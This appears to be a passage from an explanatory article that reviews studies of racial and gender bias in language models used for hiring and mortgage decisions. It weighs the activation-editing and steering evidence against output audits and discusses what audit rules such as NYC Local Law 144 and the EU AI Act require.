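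Unlike LEACE, the linear erasure method, this edit doesn't make the group averages equal. In the example, the edited averages are (3.04, 5.72) and (4.96, 4.28), so a linear probe could still separate the groups. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation turns u away from the line between the two averages. The edit should therefore be judged by its effect on decisions.

The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the rate was higher for Black applicants.

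| Model | Plain prompt | Meta details | Meta details, edited | College test | College test, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

For the college test, the researchers took the names off the résumés and added membership of an alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, represented Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory represented white applicants. All four models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Removing names, a common way to make hiring fairer, would not have prevented this.

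A college also signals prestige and region, so the gap might have had little to do with race. Karvonen and Marks argue that race explains at least part of it, because editing the model along a race direction found with other data shrank the gap. This is good evidence, which an output test alone could not provide. It would be stronger if an edit of the same size along a random direction did not shrink the gap, since any disturbance to the model might have that effect.

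### What the edit leaves and what it costs

The researchers report that the gap after the edit is typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures average over four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel, but an employer would use only one instruction. With Meta's details, Mistral's four race gaps after the edit were 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of white applicants and 0.9 and 1.8 points in favour of Black applicants, which average to 0.6. The largest remaining gap for a single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. Some of the variation in these gaps is noise, since each group had about 222 decisions and a gap of 3.2 points amounts to seven of them.

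The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, by less than half a percentage point for Mistral and Gemma-2. Gemma-3 27B dropped 1.1 points, and Gemma-3 12B dropped 3.7, from 73.2 to 69.5 percent.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B originally accepted 48.3 percent of white applicants and 58.6 percent of Black applicants. If the edit had only neutralized race and gender, one would expect both groups to end up at a rate between these two. Instead, the rates rose to 66.9 and 67.1 percent. Mistral's rates fell from 33.9 and 45.5 percent to about 33 percent for both groups, slightly below the lower original rate. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why both groups' rates moved outside the original range. The directions probably carry other information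 that matters to the decision, so an employer would have to check the quality of the edited model's choices as well as the gap between groups.

Even so, the edit transferred to new settings better than an earlier one by Nguyen and Tan (2025). In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, they asked smaller models to admit or reject university applicants. Gemma 2B favoured white and Asian names. They trained a method to find a 500-dimensional subspace for race and replaced each applicant's values in it with the average over all groups. Their measure of disparity fell from 13.5 to 5.8. But when the same profiles appeared as a bulleted list instead of running text, their edit lowered the average acceptance rate by 37 percentage points, to about 4 percent.

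### A mortgage model with even decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs of artificial mortgage applications. Each application listed a name, a credit score, an income, a county, the loan amount and its ratio to the value of the home. Gemma-3-12B answered with one letter for approval or another for denial. It approved 27.27 percent of applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs had split decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name (McNemar's test, p = 0.83). The researchers also found no significant difference in the model's confidence, measured as the score of the approval letter minus that of the denial letter.

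They then looked at the activations at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. For each layer, they subtracted the activation for the white-named application from that for its Black-named twin and averaged the differences over all pairs. This average, μ, is the model's internal race difference at that layer. Its length grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

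The difference for race starts to grow at layer 24 and peaks at layer 46, but the activations as a whole grow too, so it is about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation at both layers. Tripathy and Buckmann, who report these figures, describe the growth as the model amplifying race. A larger difference also doesn't necessarily mean a larger influence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the size of such a difference and how well adding it to the activations controlled the model.

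To test for influence, the researchers added a multiple of μ to the activation h at one layer while the model processed an application:

h′ = h + αμ

A positive α moves activations towards those for Black names, and a negative α towards those for white names. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with white names. Adding μ with α = 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. Adding μ in early or late layers had little effect.

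Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the white average had much less effect, and pushing in either direction rarely turned a denial into an approval. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a hidden one-directional bias that the model has learned to suppress in its answers.

The researchers think two further experiments support their reading. In the first, they took the differences from layers 40 to 46, where adding them no longer changed decisions, and added them at layer 24 instead. The difference from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals with an α of only 10, which suggested that the late layers still hold information about race that can affect a decision. As a control, they computed differences between pairs of names from the same racial group. These differences were much smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer decisions.

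Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also made even decisions, but pushing their activations had different effects. In Qwen, pushes worked best in the later layers and on applications with Black names, the opposite of Gemma's pattern. When the researchers pushed Llama's activations hard enough to have an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below one half, so the push had disrupted the model rather than changed its loan decision. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that someone can deliberately make Gemma discriminate by changing its instructions or a few of its parameters.

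The researchers applied ready-made sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features to four layers of Gemma and ranked the features by how strongly they differed between Black and white names, after accounting for the financial details. None of the top features recognizably represented race. Either the model spreads race over many features, as Mueller and colleagues found for simpler concepts, or the autoencoders were too small. An inspector who relied on the kind of feature list that revealed the nurse classifier's use of gender would have found nothing here, although the average difference between the two sets of names shows that the model distinguishes them.

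### Does the push reveal a bias?

The race difference can change the model's decision, but whether this shows bias depends on how much of the difference is added. Replacing a white name with a Black one adds it once, on average, and 1,500 such replacements changed almost nothing. The reversals came from adding up to 40 times that amount. The difference, μ, is about 1 percent as large as a typical activation at layer 24, so the largest addition there was roughly 40 percent as large as the activation itself, which is more than any applicant's name would add.

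A model that ignores race for every real applicant could produce all of the reported results. Suppose r measures race inside the model, with a value of 0 for white names and 0.5 for Black names, and the model approves a loan when M is positive:

M = credit − max(0, r − 5)

A good applicant has a credit value of 2 and a poor one has −2. Since r never exceeds 0.5, the second term is always zero and the name has no effect. Adding 40 times the natural difference, or 20, to r for a good applicant with a white name lowers M to 2 − 15 = −13, and the model denies the loan. Subtracting 20 for a good applicant with a Black name leaves M at 2. For poor applicants, M stays below zero either way. This lopsided pattern appears even though race plays no part in any actual decision.

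In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including ones based on average differences, all produced activations outside the model's natural range. They showed with small artificial networks that such activations can trigger pathways that ordinary inputs never use. Leaving that range is sometimes harmless, so it doesn't refute a result by itself.

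*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces a test for whether an intervention relies on unnatural activity inside the model. After the intervention, the test holds neurons in later layers within the ranges they have on ordinary text and measures how much of the change in the model's decision disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unnatural activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one grammar task with one optimized method. The paper's pushes along average differences went up to only 5 times the natural size, so the low figures don't establish that a push of 40 avoids the problem. Running the same test on the mortgage model would help settle whether it does.

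A separate problem is that the late-layer vector may have worked at a lower α simply because it was longer. The formulas in the mortgage study use the raw differences, with no mention of rescaling. The difference from layer 46 has a length of about 1,200, so multiplying it by 10 gives a push of about 12,000. If layer 24's difference had a length of 100, for example, multiplying it by 40 would give a push of only 4,000. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the multiplier and the vector's length as a critical drawback of such methods.

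The same-race control has the same weakness, because its vectors were much shorter and multiplying them by 40 changed the activations less. The control does show that Gemma's activations differ more between the two racial groups than within them. To show that the direction matters to the decision, the researchers would have to scale the same-race vectors to the length of the race difference and repeat the test.

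A test that adds a race vector to a model also needs random vectors of the same length for comparison, because any disturbance may make the model deny everyone. When Nguyen and Tan removed a random 500-dimensional subspace from Gemma 2B, it rejected every applicant in both of their main tasks. Their edit removed information rather than adding a vector, but it shows that widespread denials needn't have anything to do with race. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier findings that adding vectors computed from average differences works only within a narrow range of strengths before behaviour degrades, and that it shifts behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 percent of inputs.

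The mortgage study shows that Gemma's activations differ between the two sets of names and that large changes along that difference can reverse decisions. A hidden bias is one explanation. The evidence for it would be stronger if a small change, within the range of real applicants, steadily lowered the model's confidence, or if changing the name on a realistic application changed the outcome.

### Richer tests of the decisions

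Karvonen and Marks tested the same model, Gemma-3-12B, on realistic applications of this kind, but in hiring. With their plain prompt, it treated names almost evenly, as it did with the equally sparse mortgage prompt. When they added details about Meta, it favoured Black applicants by 7 to 13 points, depending on the instruction. Tripathy and Buckmann are right that treating names evenly in one test doesn't make a model safe. But the hiring gap is in the opposite direction to the bias they infer, and a better output test was enough to find it.

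Llama-3.1-8B, which made even decisions across names in the mortgage study and favoured Black names in the audit by Gao and colleagues, showed large gaps when another output test varied the neighbourhood. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023. One version gave the true minority share of the area's population and its relative income. The other gave the figures for a mostly white area of similar income in the same metropolitan region. For mostly Hispanic areas in New York, the model denied 54.7 percent of the original versions and 34.0 percent of the altered ones. The prompt stated the minority share outright, which a careful lender would leave out, so the test shows how the model uses that figure rather than what it would infer from an address.

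Checking only approval rates can also miss a disparity. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the one from the minority area in 12 of 15 comparisons. A rejected applicant has to address those reasons before applying again.

The outputs of hiring models conflict in a similar way. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when deciding whom to call. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 matched résumés. The average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the male version in every model and role they tried, but the male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". In a follow-up with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns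 still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Output tests can find many gaps between groups if they vary the prompt, the clue to group membership and the question. But they can't cover every combination or show why a gap exists. In the hiring study, looking inside the model helped with both problems. A single edit to the model's internals reduced gaps in several settings that the researchers hadn't used to design it, and gave them evidence that race was behind the model's preference for certain colleges.

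### What audit rules ask for

According to Gao and colleagues, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, making them subject to conformity assessments and continuing monitoring. Article 10 of the Act, as quoted by Tripathy and Buckmann, requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases". The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Agarwal and colleagues report that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae now require American mortgage lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, but that practical methods for auditing bias remain limited.

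Tripathy and Buckmann call output audits the current standard and want regulators to go further. Under their proposal, a vendor might have to show that adding a demographic difference to a model's activations doesn't systematically change its decisions. A fair model could fail this test if the size of the added difference weren't limited, because a large enough change to the activations can alter almost any decision. A usable rule would keep the change within the range that real applicants produce and compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size. Testers would also need access to the activations, which an employer or lender who rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have.
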